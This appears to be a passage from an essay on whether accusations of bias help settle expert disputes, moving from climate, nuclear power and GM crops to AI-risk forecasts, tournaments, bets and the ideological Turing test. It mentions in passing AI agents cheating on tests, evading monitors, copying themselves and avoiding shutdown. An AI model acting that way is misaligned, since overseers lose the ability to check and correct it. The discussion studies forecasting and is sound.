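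New measurements did much to settle expert opinion. In the 1990s, critics cited satellite data that showed little warming in the lower atmosphere. Other researchers then found errors in how the data accounted for the satellites' drifting orbits, and the corrected record showed more warming. The physicist Richard Muller, who distrusted the thermometer records, set up a project to check them, partly with money from a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause.

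### Nuclear power

Supporters of nuclear power often attribute opposition to an irrational dread of radiation. Opponents say that engineers and regulators are too close to the industry to see its dangers. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* reports that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

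Death rates support the experts. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The nuclear figure depends heavily on Chernobyl, where about 30 people died within months and estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. The World Health Organization expected up to 4,000 such deaths among the people most exposed. A 2006 report commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000. Using 60,000 would raise the rate for nuclear power to about 0.6, still about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

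Much of the disagreement about Chernobyl concerns low doses of radiation. Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small it is. By the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, giving a million people a thousandth of a sievert each would cause 50 deaths. But about 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 400, so nobody could detect the extra 50 by counting deaths.

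Experts can therefore disagree for decades. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies endorsed the proportional assumption, while the French academies of science and medicine doubted that it holds at low doses. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, by David Richardson and colleagues, found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at fairly low levels. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese says that geneticists in the 1950s exaggerated the danger of radiation to win research money, a charge similar to the one critics make against climate scientists. The physicist Jan Beyea has replied that Calabrese misread the historical record.

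Engineers were much less reliable at predicting whether accidents would happen. In 1975 a US government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites. A review committee could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

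By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the accident rate Rasmussen estimated, the chance of at least three accidents as serious as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima was only about 4 percent. But his team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. If Chernobyl is left out, the chance of at least two such accidents is about 16 percent. These figures suggest the estimate was too low but don't prove it.

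Officials elsewhere were also too confident. In February 1986 Ukraine's minister of power told the magazine *Soviet Life* that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years, and in April a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, although the plant's defenses were designed for less than 6. Managers treated the figure as hypothetical and had not raised the defenses when a wave of about 14 meters hit in 2011. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records.

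Yet fear did more harm at Fukushima than radiation. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation and more than 2,300 deaths, many of them among the elderly, to the evacuation and its aftermath. After each accident, experts revised their opinion of how reactors fail, paying more attention to operators' mistakes and to disasters that disable several safety systems at once, but they did not come to share the public's view of nuclear power. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 65 percent of members of a large American scientific association favored building more nuclear plants, compared with 45 percent of the public.

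### Genetically modified crops

Scientists and the public disagree even more about genetically modified (GM) food. In the same Pew research, 88 percent of the scientists thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Opponents say seed companies have bought the science. Supporters say opponents are ignorant or have an instinctive horror of unnatural food.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It also compared patterns of disease in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little, and saw no differences that pointed to harm. But it did not endorse everything the industry had promised. It found no clear sign that the crops had made American yields grow faster, and it called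 herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, the leading seed company, had argued that weeds were unlikely to become resistant to its herbicide glyphosate, which many GM crops can tolerate.

Links with industry seem to affect research on genetically modified crops. In 2011 Johan Diels and colleagues examined 94 studies of the crops' health risks or nutrition and found that those with an author employed by the industry were more likely to favor the product. Funding alone made no significant difference. In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues found that studies of insect-resistant crops were about 50 percent more likely to reach conclusions favorable to the industry when there was a conflict of interest. Some of this could be a selection effect, because companies might choose to study their most promising crops.

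Lawsuits over glyphosate later produced internal Monsanto emails. In one, an employee described how the company had ghostwritten parts of an influential safety review, which the journal retracted in 2025. But the review covered the herbicide, and the emails do not undermine the hundreds of studies of GM food by other researchers.

Opponents have produced biased research as well. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats that had eaten GM maize and developed huge tumors. He used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumors anyway. Part of his funding came from supermarket chains that sold food as GM-free. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, and another journal republished it the next year.

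In 2019, Philip Fernbach of the University of Colorado and his colleagues tested the charge that opponents of genetically modified (GM) food are ignorant. They asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then had them judge 15 statements about science, such as "electrons are smaller than atoms," for a score between −45 and 45. On average, the strongest opponents scored lowest on science and rated their understanding of GM food highest. Each step up a seven-point scale of opposition went with a science score 1.35 points lower and a self-rating 0.26 points higher, also on a seven-point scale.

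People with almost no objection to GM food also claimed to understand it better than moderates did, so confidence did not rise steadily with opposition. In France and Germany, strong opponents again claimed more understanding, but the decline in knowledge as opposition grew was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, Robinson (2019) objects that the research labels opponents as ignorant extremists. She was writing for GMWatch, which campaigns against the crops, but there are good reasons to be cautious about the research. A quiz about electrons and DNA doesn't measure what people know about seed patents or weeds. Fernbach's team partly answered this with another survey, in which 73 percent of respondents gave health or food safety as their main reason for opposition. The original results are also averages for the general public, so they are no reason to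 dismiss a plant scientist's objections.

Rejecting the scientific consensus does not always go with ignorance, either. Fernbach's team gave the same quiz to another 499 adults but asked for their views on climate change instead of GM food. People with stronger doubts about human-caused climate change tended to score lower, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. In Field's survey on AI, the least worried respondents knew the least about the subject, although he asked mainly about concepts that worried people use.

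### Cultural cognition as a common explanation

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has proposed that disputes like these have a common cause, which he calls cultural cognition. People tend to form beliefs about a risk that fit the values of their group. Someone who thinks business has too much power will believe in dangers that call for regulating it more readily than someone who admires private enterprise.

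In one experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave some of their 1,111 American participants the results of an invented test of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have made things worse. Many people conclude that it worked because they see the 223 who used it and got better. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table whose rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and whose columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer sometimes counted for the ban and sometimes against it.

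Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points, compared with about 25 among the less numerate. Kahan concluded that people use their abilities to defend their group's position. If so, better education could make a dispute worse.

The second part of this result has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 found that people interpreted such tables in their own side's favor, but did not find that numerate people did so more. Michael Stagnaro and colleagues also found no link with numerical ability in a large American sample in 2023. The first part is open to Baron and Jost's objection that prior beliefs can reasonably affect how people judge evidence.

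Cultural cognition explains the dispute over climate better than the one over GM crops. Americans' opinions of climate change follow their politics closely, but their opinions of GM food hardly do. Group loyalty may still matter among organic farmers or plant breeders, but a theory based on broad political values does not explain why so many people of all parties distrust GM food.

### What the older disputes suggest about AI

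People who raised the alarm were right about some questions in all three disputes, and so were people who offered reassurance.

| Dispute | Alarm was closer to the truth | Reassurance was closer to the truth | Evidence of bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Fossil fuels would warm the planet | The hottest models and highest emissions scenario were unrealistic | Exxon's leaders contradicted its scientists |
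| Nuclear power | Reactors could melt down | Nuclear power would kill far fewer people than coal | TEPCO falsified safety records |
| GM crops | Weeds would become resistant | The food was as safe as other food | Monsanto ghostwrote parts of a review of its herbicide |

People accused of alarmism were right in some of these disputes and wrong in others, as were people accused of denial, so neither charge is a reliable sign that someone is wrong. Three famous disputes are not a representative sample, so they can't show which group is right more often. Bad faith is also a poor guide to the facts. Exxon and Monsanto both misled the public, but Exxon's critics were right that the planet would warm, and Monsanto was right that the food was safe.

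The dispute over AI most resembles the one over nuclear power in the 1970s, when experts had to estimate the chance of a disaster far worse than any accident that had happened at a nuclear power plant. Rasmussen's team could start from measured failure rates for pumps and valves. Researchers now measure how often AI agents cheat on tests or evade monitors, but nobody knows how to use such figures to calculate the chance of permanently losing control of AI. Climate scientists could compare their projections with decades of temperature records, and food scientists could compare continents where people ate many genetically modified foods with continents where they ate few. Companies replace AI models too quickly for anyone to collect decades of data on a particular one.

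AI also lacks an assessment body with the IPCC's standing. When the newest climate models projected temperatures that were too high, the IPCC could weigh them against other evidence and publish a corrected range. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI only in 2025. Neither has produced an estimate of the chance of catastrophe that both camps accept, so people cite surveys and famous names instead.

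The conduct of the companies differs most. Oil companies reassured the public while their own scientists warned them in private, but several leaders of AI companies say publicly that their technology could kill everyone. Internal documents could therefore embarrass these leaders in two ways. Emails in which an executive laughed at the danger would support the charge that the warnings are marketing. Emails in which he estimated a higher chance of disaster than he had told Congress would support Coxon's remark that executives are more frightened than they sound in the press.

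## How to turn a charge of bias into a prediction that can fail

Many of the camps' forecasts about which exams AI will pass and how fast it will improve can now be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. An accusation of bias usually implies that such forecasts will be wrong in one direction. An accuser who names that direction in advance makes a prediction that can fail.

### A procedure

A charge like "those people are in denial" is hard to test because almost any behavior fits it. A skeptic who argues back looks defensive, and one who doesn't looks as if he is avoiding the subject. An accuser can do better in five steps:

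1. Name the group, the bias and the direction of the error. "Superforecasters expect the world to change slowly, so their dates for AI milestones are too late" is specific enough to test, while "skeptics are biased" is not.
2. Say what an unbiased group would do. A forecaster whose median date for a milestone is the end of 2026 thinks it equally likely to arrive before or after then, so an unbiased forecaster should see about half of her milestones arrive early.
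3. Choose questions that will resolve, with rules clear enough for both camps to accept the answer.
4. Fix the test before looking at the results, including which results would count against the charge.
5. List the rival explanations, such as missing information or bad luck, and look for a result that would distinguish them from bias.

Skipping the fourth step makes it easy to find bias where there is none. Suppose a test wrongly labels an unbiased group as biased 5 percent of the time. Someone who runs it on ten unbiased groups has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that looks biased, and can then leave out the groups that don't.

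### Four kinds of test

The simplest test uses signed error, which shows whether each forecast was too early or too late. If a group's predicted dates are mostly too late, it underestimated progress. But signed error doesn't show the cause, because the group might have been prejudiced or might not have heard about the latest models.

If the accuser has named the right cause, people with more exposure to it should make larger errors. For example, if owning shares in AI companies makes staff expect too much of AI, the staff with the most shares should overestimate progress the most. The proximity hypothesis makes a similar prediction about engineers who spend more time on models' failures. But people partly choose their exposure, and someone may keep more shares because he was already enthusiastic about AI.

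Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the supposed cause for a randomly chosen half of the group. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions about politics and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Because the payments gave people no new information about the questions, much of the gap was not sincere belief. To test whether fear of ridicule affects AI researchers' forecasts, an experimenter could similarly tell a randomly chosen half of them that their forecasts will appear under their names.

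The last test is whether the same error appears on unrelated topics. A person who is fearful by temperament should overestimate other dangers as well, and one who always expects life to go on as usual should also be slow to recognize other technological changes. If the error appears only with AI, temperament is a poor explanation, but a cause specific to AI, such as those shares, is still possible.

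### Twenty milestones

Suppose a believer says that a group of skeptics underestimates AI progress. In 2024 the group gave median dates for 20 milestones, all before the end of 2026. In January 2027 the believer finds that 15 of the 20 arrived before their median dates.

If the group was unbiased and the milestones were independent, each had an even chance of arriving early, like a coin landing heads. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and 21,700 of those include at least 15 heads, so chance would produce at least 15 early arrivals about 2 percent of the time. If the believer had not named a direction in advance, 15 late arrivals would have counted just as much, and the figure would be about 4 percent.

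AI milestones are far from independent, though. One better training method can bring forward results in mathematics, programming and translation together. Suppose the 20 milestones fall into four clusters of five, and all five in a cluster arrive early or late together. Fifteen early arrivals are then like three heads in four coin tosses, and three or more heads would come up by chance about 31 percent of the time. So 15 out of 20 could be strong evidence of bias or almost none, depending on how closely the milestones are linked. An accuser can reduce the problem by choosing milestones that depend on different things, such as a mathematics contest, a robot's dexterity and the number of people who lose their jobs.

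All the median dates must also have passed. A milestone expected in 2050 can count as early today but can't count as late until 2050, so including distant dates skews the tally toward early arrivals. For example, AI mastered the Putnam mathematics contest about 25 years before the 2016 survey's median forecast, but that miss can't fairly be counted until the dates for everything else the researchers expected around 2050 have passed too.

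### The Maes–Garreau law

One old accusation is that people who predict AI hope to see it before they die. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favorable predictions about a future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime (AI Impacts, *The Maes-Garreau Law*). One possible motive is that a superintelligent machine might cure aging.

The law is specific enough to be proved wrong, because it implies that older people should predict a shorter wait for AI. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive at the very end of their life, a 30-year-old would say it was 50 years away and a 60-year-old would say 20.

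Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this with 95 dated predictions. Of the predictions they could check against the predictor's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In the same data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, where the law in its pure form would give −1. Older people did expect AI sooner, but by so little that the law probably doesn't apply to human-level AI. Another effect could be hiding it, such as older researchers becoming more cautious after seeing more promises fail. The law is also about favorable predictions, and someone who fears AI has no wish to live to see it, so a better test would separate hopeful predictors from frightened ones.

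Armstrong and Sotala did find that people most often placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future. People may choose that range because it is soon enough to interest an audience and distant enough that few will remember a failed prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala didn't test that explanation. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and they agreed with her. The mistake doesn't affect the test of age. Grace could find it because they had made their data public, which people who accuse either camp of bias rarely do.

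### The persuasion tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts between June and October 2022. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had written. They could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

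The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not bring the two sides materially closer. If the gap existed because one side hadn't heard the other's arguments, the discussion should have narrowed it.

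Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence they like when they won't soon be proven wrong. They support this with their finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. These results fit motivated reasoning, but the forecasts also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come late.

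By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
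| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How strongly this counts against the forecasters depends again on whether the results shared a cause. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one breakthrough was bound to produce them all, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. The experts may just have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters, even if one breakthrough produced all four results.

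The tournament also lets us run the test on an unrelated topic, because the same people forecast climate technology. If superforecasters underestimate all technology, those forecasts should have been too pessimistic as well, but they were too optimistic. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 10,000. So a general bias against technology doesn't explain their errors.

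Superforecasters may well have a habit of expecting little change, which is a weaker version of the charge. On all four AI questions and both climate questions, they expected less progress than the experts did. This made them less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, for which the experts had predicted $3.50 and 0.60 million tons. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Whether the habit is a bias depends on how fast the thing they are forecasting changes.

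The institute also scored a simple rule that always predicted no change, as someone with normalcy bias would. Individual forecasters failed to beat it, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. Expecting life to go on as usual is a good rule for most questions, so a believer who accuses skeptics of normalcy bias needs to explain why AI is an exception, and the benchmark results are a fair start.

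### How the choice of questions can reverse the result

Two attempts to score AI forecasts in 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

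AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it calls "loudest". By September, five had resolved and four of those had failed, all because the predictor expected too much of AI. The four were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

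Both scorecards could be right. Todd scored mainly benchmarks and revenue, while the failed predictions in the ledger are mostly about AI taking over people's work. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

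People seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while some of the best-known forecasters overestimated how soon it would change workplaces. Someone who wants to show that believers are guilty of hype can therefore choose questions about jobs, and someone who wants to show that skeptics are in denial can choose questions about mathematics. A fair test requires agreeing on the mix of questions in advance, preferably with someone from the accused camp.

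Widely publicized predictions are also a biased sample, because a forecast that AI will make radiologists obsolete gets more attention than one that it won't. Todd may be biased himself, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he gives figures for his own wrong forecasts, and most of those forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

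In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents help to design so that both sides agree on what would count as evidence. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median member of the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent.

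The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk. For each one, they estimated the risk if the answer was yes and if it was no. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even a top crux would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

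One reason is that alarming news can raise both camps' estimates. Suppose a believer whose estimate is 20 percent sees an even chance that the testers will find such abilities, and would move to 28 percent if they did. She must then move to 12 percent if they don't, because her present estimate has to be the average of the two. A skeptic might rise from 0.12 to 1 percent after the alarming result. The gap between them would then widen from about 20 points to 27, although both had responded sensibly. It would narrow only if the testers didn't find the abilities.

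The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and concerned participants 40 percent when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Skeptics thought a claim as unusual as human extinction needed strong evidence, while concerned participants thought building something smarter than people was so unusual that evidence was needed to show it would be safe.

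The result counts against the accusation of ignorance, because both groups spent weeks on each other's arguments and hardly changed their views. Motivated reasoning could still explain the disagreement, but so could an honest difference in starting assumptions, and the study can't distinguish between them. It also can't separate opinion from profession, because every concerned participant was a domain expert and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement, so they can't represent either camp.

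### Bets

A bet forces two people to agree on what they are predicting, and a careless prediction can lose them money. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks for AI, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91 percent. A loss would show that he was overconfident about this forecast, but not that he usually is.

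In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who were both worried about AI, estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent and Christiano gave 8 percent. AI did win gold, which favored Yudkowsky by a factor of two. An onlooker who had thought the two equally good guides to AI progress should now put the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide at two to one, or about 67 percent. Although the win was surprising, the change is modest because both men had thought it unlikely.

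Betting on extinction is harder, because nobody would be left to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. But doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, so the bet is hard to tell from a loan, and Yudkowsky could have accepted it without thinking extinction more likely than not.

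Prizes may suit some forecasts better than bets. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternatives to their scenario. A skeptic who enters has to write down what they expect to happen instead, and events can then count against both scenarios.

### Forecasts revised in 2026

The way a forecaster revises her estimates can reveal a bias before the outcome is known. If she puts the chance of an event at 20 percent and thinks there is a 50 percent chance she will raise that to 30 percent next year, she should expect to lower it to 10 percent otherwise. If her estimates keep rising year after year, she is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence, and others could have improved her forecasts by raising them slightly.

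Forecasts on the website Metaculus fit this pattern for a while. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that in 2021 the site's users expected the first general AI to arrive in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that, in 2033. But three forecasts are too few to establish a bias, and believers have a reason to quote a period when the dates were getting earlier.

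The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts in both directions.

| Published | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its earlier models |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 |

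AI Futures Project made the first revision in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and partly reversed it in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These changes suggest that the group can become less alarmed as well as more alarmed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded the group's own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At those rates, a year of predicted progress took 16 to 18 months, so the group had predicted faster progress than occurred, as skeptics would expect.

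The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, such a speedup had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. Kokotajlo had expected AI to outdo human researchers sooner than his colleagues did, but even he had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. The whole group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, and puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

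Other forecasters changed their dates at about the same time. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates in response to METR's report. Groups that revise their forecasts after reading the same document are no more independent than milestones that depend on the same breakthrough. If METR's estimate is too high, all of these groups will be wrong.

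In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress already accept that AI may automate that research. They doubt that it would then surpass experts in everything else, because collecting data in other fields takes time. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli's argument explains how the forecasters could have gone wrong without accusing them of panic.

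A skeptic who suspects panic can turn that suspicion into a prediction, such as that METR's later estimates of the speedup will be lower or that 2027 will end without an AI that replaces the best researchers. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the two sides should agree beforehand on what would count as one. Otherwise the group could blame a failed forecast on some new regulation. One outcome can't refute a forecast of a 35 to 65 percent chance, since either outcome is compatible with even odds. Supporting a charge of bias against the group would take many such forecasts.

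### Errors about speed and errors about danger

The main limit of this method is that almost all scored forecasts are about how fast AI improves, while the accusations are mostly about danger. A person could predict every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about whether people can control the AI.

The persuasion tournament provides the best available evidence on whether people who are accurate about short-range questions tend to hold any particular opinion about long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the short-range questions covered only three years, and the tournament's most and least accurate groups scored so similarly that it was hardly possible to tell from the scores who had better judgment.

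Someone who misjudged the speed of AI progress may or may not need to change their estimate of the danger, depending on how they reached it. Suppose two skeptics both put the chance of catastrophe this century at 0.5 percent. One thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but a 50 percent chance that it will cause one if it does. The other thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such powerful AI, but only a 1 percent chance that people would lose control of it. If rapid progress then convinces both that powerful AI is 90 percent likely, the first skeptic's estimate should rise to 45 percent, and the second's to only 0.9 percent.

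Failed predictions about AI's abilities, like the ones Alexander collected from Pinker, are therefore serious evidence against a skeptic of the first kind but very little against one of the second. The adversarial collaboration suggests that speed matters to some real skeptics, since those who saw little danger by 2100 saw a good deal over a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the same long-range worry among skeptics. If AI is moving faster than they assumed, some of that danger may come this century. The skeptics might reply that faster progress would also produce better safety tools sooner.

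Believers have the same problem in reverse. If 2027 passes without the AI that Lifland and colleagues expect, their dates will have been too early, but that AI could be just as dangerous if it arrived in 2035. More time to prepare would probably reduce the risk, though nobody knows by how much.

Forecasts about safety would come closer to what the camps dispute. Before each new generation of models, believers and skeptics could predict how often agents will evade monitoring, how many will break into outside systems, and how long operators will take to notice. If believers' figures were too high year after year, even when they had judged the models' abilities correctly, that would be much better evidence of alarmism than a benchmark reached later than they predicted. Likewise, if skeptics' figures were always too low, that would be evidence of complacency. But these forecasts concern failures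 that people survive and can count, and a forecaster who judges those well may still misjudge a failure that nobody can correct.

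## Stating the other side's case as a check on charges of bias

One way to check an accusation of bias is to ask the accuser to state the opposing view and let people who hold it judge the result. This is quicker than scoring forecasts, which can take years. The check applies both to skeptics who say that only fear could make someone expect extinction from AI and to believers who say that skeptics are in denial.

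### The ideological Turing test

In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. In Caplan's version, the ideological Turing test, someone pretends to hold an opposing view, and people who hold it try to spot the impostor.

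Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He added that a fair comparison needs people from the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's theory shows little.

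The real liberals provide a baseline, because judges will suspect some of them too. If 60 judges guessed at random, each of the six people would get about ten votes. An impostor who got 12 votes would have done nearly as well as the real liberals, who would average 9.6. If he got 16, he probably gave himself away, since random guessing would produce that many or more only about 3 percent of the time.

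In an ideological Turing test, the judges must not know who is pretending. The law professor Ilya Somin tried to write like a liberal, and more readers found the attempt unconvincing than convincing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributes this partly to his readers knowing he was a libertarian. He also thinks he used too little aggressive rhetoric, which suggests that judges respond to tone as well as argument.

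### Three ways to restate an argument

Passing the test is different from being charitable and from steelmanning, which means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument one can construct. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a typical believer's argument. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be competent enough to gain power, so they will end up controlling the future. A skeptic could restate this argument in three ways.

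| Method | What the skeptic tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological Turing test | Say what a believer would say | "We're building AI that pursues its own goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals safe. Once it's more capable than we are, it will take control and we won't get it back." |
| Charity | Read unclear words in the most reasonable way | "When they say people won't learn to make AI safe, they mean we might not learn in time." |
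| Steelmanning | Build the strongest case for the conclusion | "Even AI with no goals of its own is dangerous, because rival companies and armies will hand over decisions until they can't take them back." |

The skeptic's steelman fits many believers' views but misrepresents Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. It also leaves out the premise that AI will have goals of its own, perhaps because the skeptic finds it silly. Even if he refutes the steelman, he hasn't answered the argument believers gave. A believer who can't imagine powerful AI staying under control might make the same mistake by restating a skeptic's case that AI can be controlled as a case that it will stop improving.

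The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey argue in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) that strengthening an opponent's argument can be a fallacy, which they call the iron man. Younis (2026) notes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that people sometimes confuse steelmanning with a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett advises critics to restate a position so clearly and fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement, but his rule doesn't require them to improve the position.

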